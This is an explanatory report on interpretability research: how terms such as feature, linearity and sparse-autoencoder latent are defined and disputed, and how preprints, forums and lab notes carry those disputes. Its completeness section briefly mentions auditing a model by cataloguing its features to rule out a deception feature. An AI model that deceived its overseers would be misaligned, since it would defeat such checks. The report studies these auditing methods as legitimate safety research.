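# How interpretability researchers settle contested concepts through preprints, forums and revisions

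## Neural networks, the tools of interpretability, and where its arguments are published

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Engineers choose a network's overall design, but training sets the numbers that determine its behaviour, often billions of them, and nobody records what each one is for. Interpretability researchers therefore study the trained network, looking for internal quantities that correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a named landmark, and for the steps that turn those quantities into an output.

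Interpretability is a young field, and researchers still disagree about its central terms: what a *feature* is, what it means for a network to represent something *linearly*, when features are in *superposition*, and what counts as a *circuit*. Much of this argument takes place outside journals, on laboratory web pages, in forum threads, and in preprints, which are papers that authors post publicly without waiting for peer review. Each venue has its own rules about who may object to a claim and where the objection appears.

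### The basic vocabulary

Suppose a language model reads "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of" and predicts "San" as the next word. The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It is a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every word or word fragment (*token*) in the text. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a multilayer-perceptron (MLP) block then processes each token separately.

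A *neuron* is one hidden unit in a network layer; in a transformer, the word means a unit inside an MLP block. It multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results, passes the total through a simple nonlinear function and outputs a single number. A neuron with a large output at "Bridge" may respond to bridges, to San Francisco, or to several unrelated things.

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers a layer produces for one input. Researchers treat this list as a point in a high-dimensional space. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but in this simplified example the layer produces only three numbers, (2, 0, 1), at "Bridge".

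The *residual stream* is the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Halfway through the model, the vector at the token "Bridge" is that token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

A *direction* is a way of moving through this space. Researchers usually write it as a vector of length one, such as (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying the activation vector by this direction entry by entry and adding the results gives how far the activation vector extends along it: 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If texts about the bridge reliably give high values and other texts do not, a researcher may propose that the direction represents the bridge.

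A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activation vectors. Here they would collect vectors from many sentences, label each sentence by whether it mentions the bridge, and fit the classifier to the labels. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the vectors contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

Researchers test whether a model uses an internal activation by intervening on it. One such intervention, *ablation*, removes the activation to see what changes. In the example, subtracting twice the bridge direction from (2, 0, 1) leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6), which has no component along that direction. If the model then no longer predicts "San", the direction mattered to the prediction.

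*Patching* replaces an activation with one from another input. A researcher could run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", save the vector at "Tower", and insert it at "Bridge" in the original sentence. If the prediction changes to "Paris", information about the landmark passed through that point in the network.

*Steering* adds a vector to the activations to change what the model does. Adding five times the bridge direction to (2, 0, 1) gives (5, 0, 5), and the reading along the direction rises from 2 to 7. If a researcher adds the same vector while the model writes a cake recipe and bridges appear in the recipe, that supports the proposed interpretation.

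All of these methods work best when the researcher already has a direction in mind. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) supplies candidates. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The best-known example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such autoencoders on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, each unit of the autoencoder computes

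$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the vector as

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to unit $i$. Training minimises the average of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|.$$

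The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which pushes most units to zero on any given input. The second term includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making $f_i$ tiny and $\mathbf{d}_i$ huge.

Anthropic's researchers call the units of an autoencoder "features". Other researchers dispute that identification, so the neutral word *latent* is safer. The three dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent in the largest dictionary responded to both descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

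The weight λ is a human choice, and it matters. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for April, one of a series of informal notes, include results for the MLP block of a one-layer transformer, with a dictionary of 131,072 latents:

| λ | Latents active on an average input | Normalised reconstruction error | Share of the model's predictive performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
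| 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |

A heavier penalty makes the description of each input shorter but less accurate. The Anthropic team had no accepted measure of quality for making this trade-off, and chose the penalty values that gave the most useful latents for later analysis. The latents an autoencoder learns therefore depend partly on what its users hoped to do with them.

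In a small ablation study in the same April notes, Jack Lindsey trained an autoencoder on a four-layer transformer, zeroed or doubled one latent at a time, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. These changes generally harmed predictions more than other disturbances of comparable size, which Lindsey took as preliminary evidence that latents have a special influence on the model's output. Whether that influence makes them the model's own units is a separate and disputed question.

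### Distill and the case against journals

Much of the field's publishing style comes from *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. In *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) announced the journal's launch on March 20, 2017, and complained that academic journals had hardly adapted to the web. A *Distill* article could combine explanation, code, data and interactive diagrams on one page.

Distill reviewed submissions in three stages. An editor first decided whether a submission was suitable, which took roughly one to four weeks, and outside referees then spent one to three months on it. Everyone worked through GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the journal made the whole record public when it published the article. The third stage had no end date. Any reader could raise a new concern, and if the author failed to address a significant one, the editors could display it in the margin of the article,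 which few venues in any science do.

Distill (2021) stopped taking submissions on July 2, 2021, at first for a year and then indefinitely, because its volunteer editors had burned out. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping authors with diagrams and prose, and then had to accept or reject work they had helped write. They also published their own work in the journal, a practice some outsiders regarded as corrupt.

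But the editors had also changed their minds about journals. They argued that most papers would do better as self-published work, after informal review by colleagues. An author has every reason to organise such a review quickly, and a colleague concentrates on improving the paper instead of deciding whether to accept it. The editors accepted that formal review has benefits, including that it can make research groups engage with each other's criticism. That benefit is hard to replace when the argument is about definitions, because colleagues who share an author's vocabulary will catch a bad experiment but are less likely to ask whether the key word means anything.

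### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Chris Olah, who drafted the Distill essay with three others, works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which publishes much as the essay recommended. The team posts long, interactive articles on its website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, without needing an outside editor's approval.

Criticism reaches the Thread mainly by invitation or by correspondence. The team sends drafts to reviewers and prints some of their comments below the finished article. In one case these included replications by researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, and the DeepMind comment described a type of solution that the authors, in their reply, said they had not realised was possible. This is real scrutiny, but the authors had picked people they had already discussed the work with, and the pool was small. In April 2024 the Anthropic team estimated that the whole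 field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, while the team itself had 17 members. Other comments arrive long after publication, when few readers would notice them, so Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024 included a digest of recent ones.

These updates are a separate channel for short notes on unfinished work. The team asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks "for a few minutes at a lab meeting", not like a mature paper. The practice has continued in other forms. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), for example, label *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* an informal note. Some of the notes in the updates directly concern definitions, including one from July 2024 on linearity.

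The team can correct its notes quickly, as it did with a technique called "ghost grads". Large autoencoders contain many *dead* latents, which almost never activate and so waste computation. In January 2024 Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton reported that ghost grads, an extra training term, revived nearly all of them and worked significantly better than the team's previous method. It also roughly doubled the computation required. The team has since added a line above the January note to tell readers that its views have changed and refer them to the March update. By April, when a conventional paper on ghost grads might still have been in review, the team had dropped the technique because fewer than 1% of latents were dead under a new training procedure.

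A note is harder to read leniently, as its authors ask, once other work depends on it. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a full-length article, refers readers to the April 2024 notes for details of its training method. Part of the method behind one of the field's most prominent results is therefore described in a document whose authors asked readers not to treat it as a mature paper.

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

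On the forums, by contrast, critics can respond without an author's invitation. LessWrong is a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better, and it has since become a major venue for work on AI safety. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, moderators check each newcomer's first post and first comment before publishing them. Readers' votes then affect how visible a contribution is, and users who have received more upvotes have stronger votes. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so a reader can mark an objection as worth reading while disagreeing with it. This is useful in a field with many unresolved disputes, though the vote weighting favours people the community already likes.

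The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, shares a database with LessWrong but is more selective. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, but not the reverse. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of the Forum's FAQ, puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts and comments to the Forum. Since August 2021, non-members have had an easier way to submit work directly, and a decision takes perhaps a few days.

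This arrangement has caused friction, including over interpretability. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, the co-author of a long review of interpretability papers described applying for membership three times without success. The review was on the Forum, but its co-author could not answer the comments there. An administrator apologised, called this a bug, and explained that members act more like curators than authors. Almost all the researchers the founders had consulted did not want to take part in an open forum, because they expected the quality to be poor. The co-author was only partly satisfied, and pointed out that anyone can submit a paper to a conference and that getting a safety paper into one had been easier than getting a post onto the Forum.

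The forums are well suited to replications that take little time or effort. Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, then at the AI company Conjecture, had posted early results on using sparse autoencoders to separate overlapping features in simulated data. Their code was proprietary, so nobody else could run it. The post *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced the simulated part of the work and released new code for others to test and extend. Sharkey answered questions for the replication, and the post lists two more, one by a researcher at Anthropic. A journal would probably have rejected a replication of a preliminary result on toy data.

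### arXiv, OpenReview and the rule on position papers

arXiv is the main archive of preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission is scholarly and belongs in the right category, but they do not referee it. What arXiv offers instead is a reliable record. As *Submission Version Availability* explains, every version of a paper has its own date and number and stays public permanently, even if the author later withdraws the work. Authors cannot alter a posted paper without creating a new version, and *To replace an article* asks them to state what they changed, with the warning that readers will otherwise "assume the worst". Anyone can therefore compare a definition in the first version of a paper with the same definition in the third. Finding out *why* it changed is more difficult, since the explanation may be as short as "typos corrected".

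arXiv also has a formal route for criticism. Under its *Policies for specific content types*, a researcher may post a short comment on another paper, and the original authors may post a reply. Each critic gets one comment per paper, and any further exchange has to take the form of new versions of the same two documents.

OpenReview, a website where many machine-learning conferences run their peer review, provides some of what arXiv leaves out. For some conferences, notably the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), it publishes the referees' reports and the authors' replies, for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. When a referee objects that a paper's definition is vague and the authors tighten it, readers can see both the objection and the change. The referees are usually anonymous, however, and the discussion largely ends with the conference's decision, so anyone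 who thinks of an objection a year later has to raise it elsewhere.

A recent change at arXiv affects conceptual work in particular. In *Attention Authors*, a notice of October 31, 2025, arXiv announced that review articles and position papers in computer science must pass peer review at a journal or conference before it will consider them. Ordinary research papers are unaffected. arXiv made the change because it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them written with language models and, in a phrase 404 Media quoted from the announcement, "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder reported that review and position papers had never been on arXiv's list of accepted types, and that moderators had let them in at their discretion.

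An article that argues for one meaning of "feature" over another, without new experiments or theorems, can easily count as a position paper, which a conference must now accept first. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) invited position papers for 2026 and defined them as arguments for a viewpoint about what should be done, which referees judge mainly on whether the position is compelling. NeurIPS (2025), another large conference, ran its first position-paper track in 2025. Its organisers thought the usual written rebuttals could be biased and could expose reviewers to bullying, so they instead took into account a survey that asked authors, among other things, how they would change their papers in response to the reviews. Because conference review takes months and a forum post takes only an afternoon, the rule will probably push some purely conceptual arguments towards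 forums and laboratory websites. It will probably also encourage other authors to attach an experiment to what is really a proposal about terminology.

### One article, two dates

*Scaling Monosemanticity* shows how much the choice of channel can matter. Anthropic published it as a web article on May 21, 2024, but it appeared on arXiv only in May 2026. The arXiv version keeps the 2024 date on its first page and links to the web article, and its introduction still describes the team's previous paper, from 2023, as the work of "eight months ago". A reader who goes by the arXiv number alone will date the article two years too late, after much of the criticism it provoked.

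The web page, unlike a PDF, lets readers click on a latent and inspect a random sample of the texts that activate it, which is a better check than the strongest examples the authors chose to print. But arXiv's version history for the article begins in 2026, so it holds no dated copy from the two years when other researchers were first reading and disputing it. With rare exceptions, arXiv accepts formal comments only on papers it hosts, so until 2026 a critic with a short, specific objection would normally have had to expand it into a full paper, post it on a forum, or write to Anthropic.

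### When a term counts as settled

Because these venues are so uneven, conference acceptance and high vote counts are weak guides to whether researchers have resolved an argument about a word. In this report, a term is *settled* when rivals use the same definition and disagree only about evidence.

Two researchers studying the Golden Gate latent could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether it is a feature. One might use "feature" for any direction whose activity a person can describe, while the other also requires that the model use the direction in its computation. If they ablated the latent and nothing changed, the first would still call it a feature and the second would not, and no further experiment would settle the disagreement. If both had started from the second definition, both would have taken the ablation as evidence against calling the latent a feature, and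 any remaining disagreement would have been about whether the test was a good one.

A concept can pass the test even if the researchers who share its definition are all wrong for years. The agreement has to include rival researchers, because a single team can always agree on its own definition. By this standard, "dead latent" is close to settled. For ghost grads, Anthropic's researchers counted a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without activity, and a few months later they used a threshold of 10 million. They stated the threshold both times, so anyone who disagrees with the result can rerun the count.

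## What researchers mean by a feature

In ordinary machine learning, a feature is a piece of information that an engineer gives a model, such as a patient's age in a program that predicts disease. Interpretability researchers use the word for something that a network learns to represent during training. Since 2020 they have defined the term in at least five ways, and some things count as features under one definition but not another.

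### A scalar function of the input

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and that they correspond to directions. Their examples came from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They define a feature in the glossary as "a scalar function of the input", meaning any rule that turns an input into a single number.

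The glossary definition is very broad, because it counts any scalar function of the input as a feature. The average brightness of a photograph qualifies, and so does the output of every neuron. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It is a feature under this definition, though not a *pure* one, which would respond to a single underlying variable. The definition excludes anything that takes more than one number to express. Only the narrower term *meaningful feature* involves human judgement. It applies to a feature that genuinely responds to a property someone can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

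The two terms separate the definition from the claim. Networks undeniably contain scalar functions of their inputs, but whether those functions are typically meaningful is a factual question, and in 2020 many researchers doubted that they were. Some argued that image networks respond mostly to texture, and others that their colleagues had misread the neurons that looked interpretable. Olah and colleagues complained that the field had no clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that merely correlates with the object.

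To show what good evidence would look like, the researchers gave seven arguments about a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Four of the arguments concern what activates the neurons. Images optimised to activate one of them showed curves, as did the photographs that activated it most. Artificial drawings of curves activated a neuron only near its expected orientation. When the researchers rotated a photograph, the first neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. The other three arguments concern the weights. The incoming weights implement a recognisable procedure for detecting curves, later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve neurons' outputs as expected, and when the researchers set the weights by hand, they got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They could not rule out that the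 neurons also respond, in rare cases, to something other than curves.

This evidence goes well beyond what the glossary's definition requires. Under that definition, a neuron that responds to an articulable property is a meaningful feature even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. Yet some of the paper's best evidence is about how the network computes and uses the curve signal. Later definitions differ largely over whether the network must use something for it to count as a feature.

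### A neuron in a large enough network

In September 2022 Olah, by then at Anthropic, and a new group of co-authors were less willing to commit to a definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), they considered three working definitions and found fault with each.

"Toy Models of Superposition" first considers calling any function of the input a feature, which is close to the 2020 glossary's definition. It objects that this doesn't distinguish "cat" and "car", which seem to be features, from "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which seem to be mixtures of features. The definition also ignores the observation that first interested the researchers, that the same features form reliably in different models.

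Researchers then considered defining features as concepts that humans can understand. This definition excludes the mixtures, but it makes a feature's status depend on whether someone can interpret it. If AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, relied on a chemical pattern that no chemist had yet recognised, the pattern would not count as a feature until somebody understood it.

"Toy Models of Superposition" uses a working definition of a feature as a property of the input that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing". In symbols, a property $p$ is a feature if there is some size $N_p$ such that networks larger than $N_p$ reliably give $p$ its own neuron. This size may differ from one property to the next. Suppose there is an endless list of properties in order of importance, and a network with $N$ neurons gives separate neurons to the first $N/10$.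 The 500th property gets its neuron when the network has 5,000 neurons, and every other property on the list gets one at some size. Every property on the list is therefore a feature, although in any finite network most of them have no neuron of their own.

The definition works for curve detectors, because researchers find them in every vision network above some modest size. It is much less useful for a property that shows up only as part of a mixed neuron. Checking such a property would mean training a larger network and looking for the dedicated neuron, and if the search failed, the network might still have been too small. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and called the definition slightly circular. A reader on LessWrong later objected that the definition avoids a human-centred bias only by not specifying what a large network would dedicate a neuron to. Another user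 suggested in reply that features are whatever a network combines to build complicated representations out of simpler ones, but conceded that nobody could identify them without knowing the data and the network's strategy.

"Toy Models of Superposition" defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. Whether the larger network has that neuron doesn't depend on an interpreter's judgment, but someone still has to recognise that a neuron in one network and part of a mixture in another represent the same thing. The researchers said they were not "overly attached" to the definition and thought it important not to settle on one too early. Their experiments didn't require a settled definition, because they generated the features themselves and fed them to small networks instead of having to find them.

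### A direction in activation space

Researchers also use "feature" for the direction itself, a habit that goes back at least to the glossary of *Zoom In*, which adds that features in neural networks *are* directions. Elhage and colleagues are more careful. For them a feature is a property of the input, and a direction is the way a network represents it. If features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are present to degrees $x_{f_1}$ and $x_{f_2}$, and have directions $W_{f_1}$ and $W_{f_2}$, a linear representation of them is

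$$x_{f_1}W_{f_1} + x_{f_2}W_{f_2}.$$

Some researchers point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. If "feature" just means a direction, then the claim that networks represent features as directions is true by definition, and no experiment can count against it.

Defining a feature as any direction is also too broad, because even a layer that produces only three numbers has infinitely many directions, and most of them track nothing of interest. Researchers therefore also require a feature to be meaningful. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a post written to explain the 2022 paper, notes that many definitions exist and, for its purposes, defines a feature as a scalar function of a layer's neuron activations that has some qualitative meaning. This definition excludes anything the network has discarded by that layer, because the function takes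 the activations, not the input. It also excludes anything that needs several numbers at once, such as a position on a circle. Researchers still have to judge whether a function has qualitative meaning.

### What researchers say and what they do

A more recent Alignment Forum post, by someone who used to work in interpretability, contrasts the definition researchers give when asked with the one they use in practice. When asked, they tend to say that features are the computational primitives of the algorithm a network implements. Finding them is like decompiling software, where an engineer tries to recover the original program's variables from machine instructions. On this view, a feature is a variable the network actually computes with, whether or not anyone can understand it, rather than just a convenient description. But a network may not implement one clean algorithm, and even if it does,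 researchers may be unable to find it.

The post argues that in practice researchers use "feature" to mean a salient property of the input that a model represents, where changing the representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way. The bridge direction from the earlier example qualifies if adding it makes the model mention bridges in a cake recipe. A property isn't a feature in this sense if a probe can read it but it has no effect on the output. Applying this definition requires people to judge whether the property is salient and whether the change in behaviour is sensible.

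The neuron for cats and cars, the chemical pattern that no chemist has recognised, and the loop counter show how much the definitions differ. A loop counter is an internal number that tracks how many times a network has repeated some step.

| Definition of a feature | Cat-and-car neuron | Unrecognised chemical pattern | Loop counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar function of the input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
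| Human-understandable property of the input | No | Not yet | No |
| Property with its own neuron in a large enough network | No, though each trigger may be | Yes, if large networks reliably give it one | No, since it is not naturally a property of the input |
| Function of a layer's activations with qualitative meaning | Doubtful | Not yet | Yes, once someone knows what it counts |
| Salient property that researchers can manipulate | No | Not yet | No |
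| Computational primitive | Only if the network uses the mixture as one variable | Yes, if the algorithm uses it | Yes |

### Red and blue eggs and cubes

Researchers can know exactly what a layer contains and still disagree about how many features it has. The Alignment Forum post describes a hypothetical model that has to name four kinds of object: blue eggs ("bleggs"), blue cubes ("blubes"), red eggs ("reggs") and red cubes ("rubes"). One layer represents colour and shape, and the next uses them to choose a word. Researchers examine the colour-and-shape layer on twenty images.

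In a simple numerical version, the first number in the activation vector is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is +1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. A red cube is (1, 1), a red egg (1, −1), a blue cube (−1, 1) and a blue egg (−1, −1). The layer can be described with the two obvious features, colour and shape, or with four features, one for each kind of object. In the four-feature description, the red-cube direction is (1, 1) divided by √2, and multiplying it by √2 gives (1, 1) exactly.

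Looking at the next layer does not settle the matter, because researchers can describe the same calculation in different ways. Suppose the layer scores the word "rube" by adding the two numbers. One researcher can say that the sum combines evidence about colour and shape, while another can say that it measures how well the vector matches the red-cube direction.

The twenty-feature description comes from details that the numerical version leaves out. A furry surface might make "blegg" slightly more likely and a translucent one "blube", so each image's vector also differs slightly in other dimensions. Colour and shape don't capture these small differences. A list with one feature per image reproduces all twenty vectors exactly, but it is useless for a twenty-first image.

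If an engineer had set the weights by hand to compute colour and shape, those two would be the computational primitives, but the definition that researchers use in practice wouldn't single them out. Redness and being a red egg are both salient properties that researchers can manipulate, so a list of colours and shapes qualifies, and so does a list of coloured objects. A sparse autoencoder might not find the engineer's variables either. Its latents can't be negative, so it would need separate directions for red, blue, cube and egg. If every direction has length one, the sparsity penalty on a red cube is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2 with separate directions for red and cube, and to about 1.41 with a single red-cube direction, so the penalty favours the list of objects.

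The post's author used to think that such a result would make autoencoders useless, but no longer does. Software testers routinely divide inputs into classes that a program should treat alike, then test each class. Researchers can do the same if a model behaves consistently within each of the four kinds of object. Even a list of memorised items may be the right description when a model has memorised something, such as celebrities' birthdays. The author therefore places features on a spectrum, from memorised data points through cases to true primitives.

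Researchers find different descriptions useful, but the descriptions do not all lead to the same predictions. In one example, subtracting 2 from the first number turns a red cube into a blue cube and a red egg into a blue egg. Someone who describes the objects by colour and shape would expect one change to work on both, while someone with a list of four objects would have to record two separate facts. The author accepts that a description built on the wrong units will probably generalise differently from the network.

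### Three accounts of modular addition

The same post has a real example of how hard it is to identify primitives. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock where 9 + 5 gives 2. The network represents each number by sines and cosines, and a standard identity shows why that helps:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b.$$

To use the identity, the network has to multiply. In the first account, the researchers checked the network's MLP block on every possible input and concluded that it multiplied the sines and cosines, although they could not say how. The author later proposed a mechanism based on the fact that

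$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

According to this second account, the block approximated each square with straight-line pieces and took the difference. A later paper found that it was instead approximating a trigonometric integral that equals the correct answer.

The researchers had tested all of the network's behaviour, but the list of intermediate quantities still changed, from products to squares to an integral. Anyone who had called the squares "features", meaning computational primitives, would have been wrong, even though this is one of the most closely studied small networks in the field. The author knows of no definite primitives outside toy models trained on algorithmic tasks like this one. A mistaken account would be harder to catch in a language model, where nobody can check every input.

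### Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, Smith (2024) argues that researchers who leave "feature" vague can commit themselves to a theory without noticing. Lewis Smith worked on Google DeepMind's interpretability team but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. To keep the argument clear, Smith calls a direction in activation space an *atom* and keeps "feature" for whatever the atom might stand for.

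The hypothesis starts with a premise about linearity. Its weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are atoms, and its strong form is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith thought the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because finding many linear features gives little evidence about what else a network contains.

The second premise, monosemanticity, is that each atom has one meaning, which a person can understand by looking at that atom alone. This does not follow from linearity, because a network might compute entirely with atoms that nobody can interpret. A network might also represent familiar concepts in a more complicated format.

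Together, strong linearity and monosemanticity imply completeness, meaning that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the network's whole computation. Some AI safety proposals depend on completeness. Elhage and colleagues had discussed listing all of a model's features to establish what it does *not* do, for example that no feature for deception takes part in certain computations. That argument fails if the catalogue can be incomplete.

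Smith was unsure how many researchers would defend all of these claims together, but thought they often assumed them in their methods. When researchers rank atoms by how easily a person can interpret the texts that activate them, they take monosemanticity for granted.

Smith argues against strong linearity using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of *tacit* representation. A chess player may picture the board mentally, but choosing a move from that picture is much the same problem as choosing one from the real board. At some point the player must act according to the rules without consulting another inner statement of them. Smith also gives the example of the chess program AlphaZero. If it picks one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave a better expected result, there may be no place inside it where anyone could read the reason. Smith would be surprised to find a literal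 search of this kind in a language model, but uses the example to show that a system can act on knowledge it does not state internally.

Monosemanticity is hard to apply even to ordinary words. "Dog" and "greyhound" both look like simple concepts, but it is unclear whether a network should have one feature for both, two features, or one feature with variations. A loop counter has a simple job but no clear meaning in terms of the input. Meaning may also vary with context. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, Smith found atoms that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that activated them most strongly suggested something narrower. Smith concluded that an atom's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may differ between contexts.

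The objection to completeness resembles the example of the eggs and cubes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, which Smith counts as six atoms. A catalogue that is too large may instead list the nine combinations or even, in the limit, every data point. Smith compares this to Borges's character Funes, who remembers everything and gives each number its own name, but cannot see that he has lost the number system. The Alignment Forum post is less critical of such lists, and which view makes sense depends on what the catalogue is used for. Nine entries are enough for testing nine known kinds of object. But if researchers had built the catalogue from data without any green triangles, it would have only eight entries and none would match the first green triangle given to the network, while the six atoms could still describe it as green and a triangle.

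Smith did not conclude that researchers should stop looking for features. Finding an example of worrying behaviour requires only the weak form of linearity, but guaranteeing that no such behaviour exists requires something close to the strong hypothesis.

### What experiment could decide it

In the comments under the essay, one reader agreed that "strong linearity is false" and "strong linearity is true but the features are uninterpretable" were different ideas, but doubted that researchers could tell them apart with existing techniques. The reader had recently worked on a large test of steering vectors, in which steering had worked poorly for many concepts, and took this as weak evidence against strong linearity. The evidence is weak because a steering vector can fail for other reasons, such as a poor choice of vector.

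Smith replied that strong linearity did seem to imply that a sufficiently large and well-tuned autoencoder should converge on a fixed set of true features. As far as Smith knew, nobody had seen this happen, even in toy models.

Another commenter asked what experiment could separate the two ideas even in principle. One answer was that researchers first needed a definition of "feature" that did not rely on human interpretation. Smith thought a test was already possible, because a structure that clearly served some purpose in the algorithm but did not fit the feature model would count against the hypothesis. Smith cited a paper on multidimensional features as a partial example. The commenter said this test needed a more specific definition, so Smith defined a feature, for the purposes of the strong hypothesis, as a linear direction in activation space with a specific function in the model. A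 mechanism that was hard to express in terms of such directions would then be evidence against the hypothesis. Smith added that people could always rescue the hypothesis by making "feature" vaguer, and often did.

The commenter then asked whether the MLP blocks in every transformer were already counterexamples, since they are nonlinear. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading. But that nonlinearity does not by itself contradict Elhage and colleagues, who expected features to be nonlinear functions of the input and claimed only that networks *represent* them linearly. An MLP block can read linear directions, do something nonlinear and write its results to other linear directions. It is a counterexample only if part of what it does cannot be described in terms of such directions, and showing that takes the kind of detailed work that produced three accounts of modular addition.

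In the thread, Smith also qualified a claim that Smith had treated as safe, that there is strong evidence for weak linearity. Some readers had marked that sentence with a shrug. Smith conceded that the evidence showed networks represent at least some things as directions, and that it was a bit of a leap from there to "some or many features".

In a later review of the essay for LessWrong's annual look back at older posts, Smith took a stronger position, writing that the title should have been that the strong feature hypothesis *is* wrong. To Smith, the regress argument now seemed to refute any version that included monosemanticity. The argument is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still need to explain how the feature "understands" the concept. This is a convincing objection to treating a feature as a full explanation. For example, a feature for Arabic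 text could respond to the alphabet or to grammar, and we cannot tell which from its label. But the argument does not show that the feature is absent or that it has more than one meaning.

Smith also reported that the strong view, once extremely widespread, had lost much of its following, but doubted that the essay was the main cause. The review says it should have described the hypothesis more explicitly. The clearest statement of what would refute the hypothesis is in a reply to a comment, so people who read only the essay would miss it.

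### Which definitions are still in use

Researchers still use several of these definitions side by side. Theoretical papers often assume that features exist and don't need to say how to find them. Studies of language models mostly treat features as salient properties that researchers can manipulate, while discussions of the field's ultimate purpose tend to treat them as computational primitives. Some experimental papers use the word for the units of a tool. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, for instance, describes a method called a cross-layer transcoder as explaining a network's computation through "learned features". Here a feature is whatever the tool has learned, which may or may not also be one of the network's own variables.

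Researchers do not always say which meaning of "feature" they intend. In their 2024 survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that researchers often fail to define the basic causal units behind the mechanisms they discuss. They recommend describing each study by its *mediator*, the part of the network through which the input affects the output, such as a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction that does not line up with any neuron. Researchers can then measure the mediator's indirect effect by changing its value and seeing how much a measure of the output changes. For example, if the model gives "San" a probability of 0.9 after a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, and 0.3 once researchers remove the direction that represents the bridge, the indirect effect on that probability is 0.6.

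Researchers who adopt this vocabulary can rerun an experiment when they disagree about the size of an effect, but that doesn't settle what a feature is, because colour and "red egg" can both have large effects in the same layer. The choice of definition matters most when someone counts features. Anthropic's researchers fixed the size of their 34-million-latent dictionary before they trained it, so that number is not an estimate of how many properties Claude 3 Sonnet represents or how many variables it computes with.

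## Whether sparse autoencoders find features

Much of the confusion over counting features comes from calling an autoencoder's latents "features", a habit that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did a lot to spread. The Anthropic researchers supposed that a network has a basic set of meaningful directions from which it builds more complex ones, and they called the basic directions features. They then trained an autoencoder to look for them, and called the directions it learned features too.

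The researchers left open whether models are really composed of features or are only conveniently described that way. Because they shared the word "feature", that question was easy to overlook.

### The objective and the evidence from 2023

The 2023 autoencoder was trained with the same objective as the later one for Claude 3 Sonnet, except that the researchers fixed the length of every direction at one. Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty depends on meaning or on the model's output, so an autoencoder could do well by capturing patterns in the text that the network never uses. Bricken and colleagues therefore checked whether changing a latent alters the model's predictions in a way that fits the texts that activate it. The training objective cannot explain such a match.

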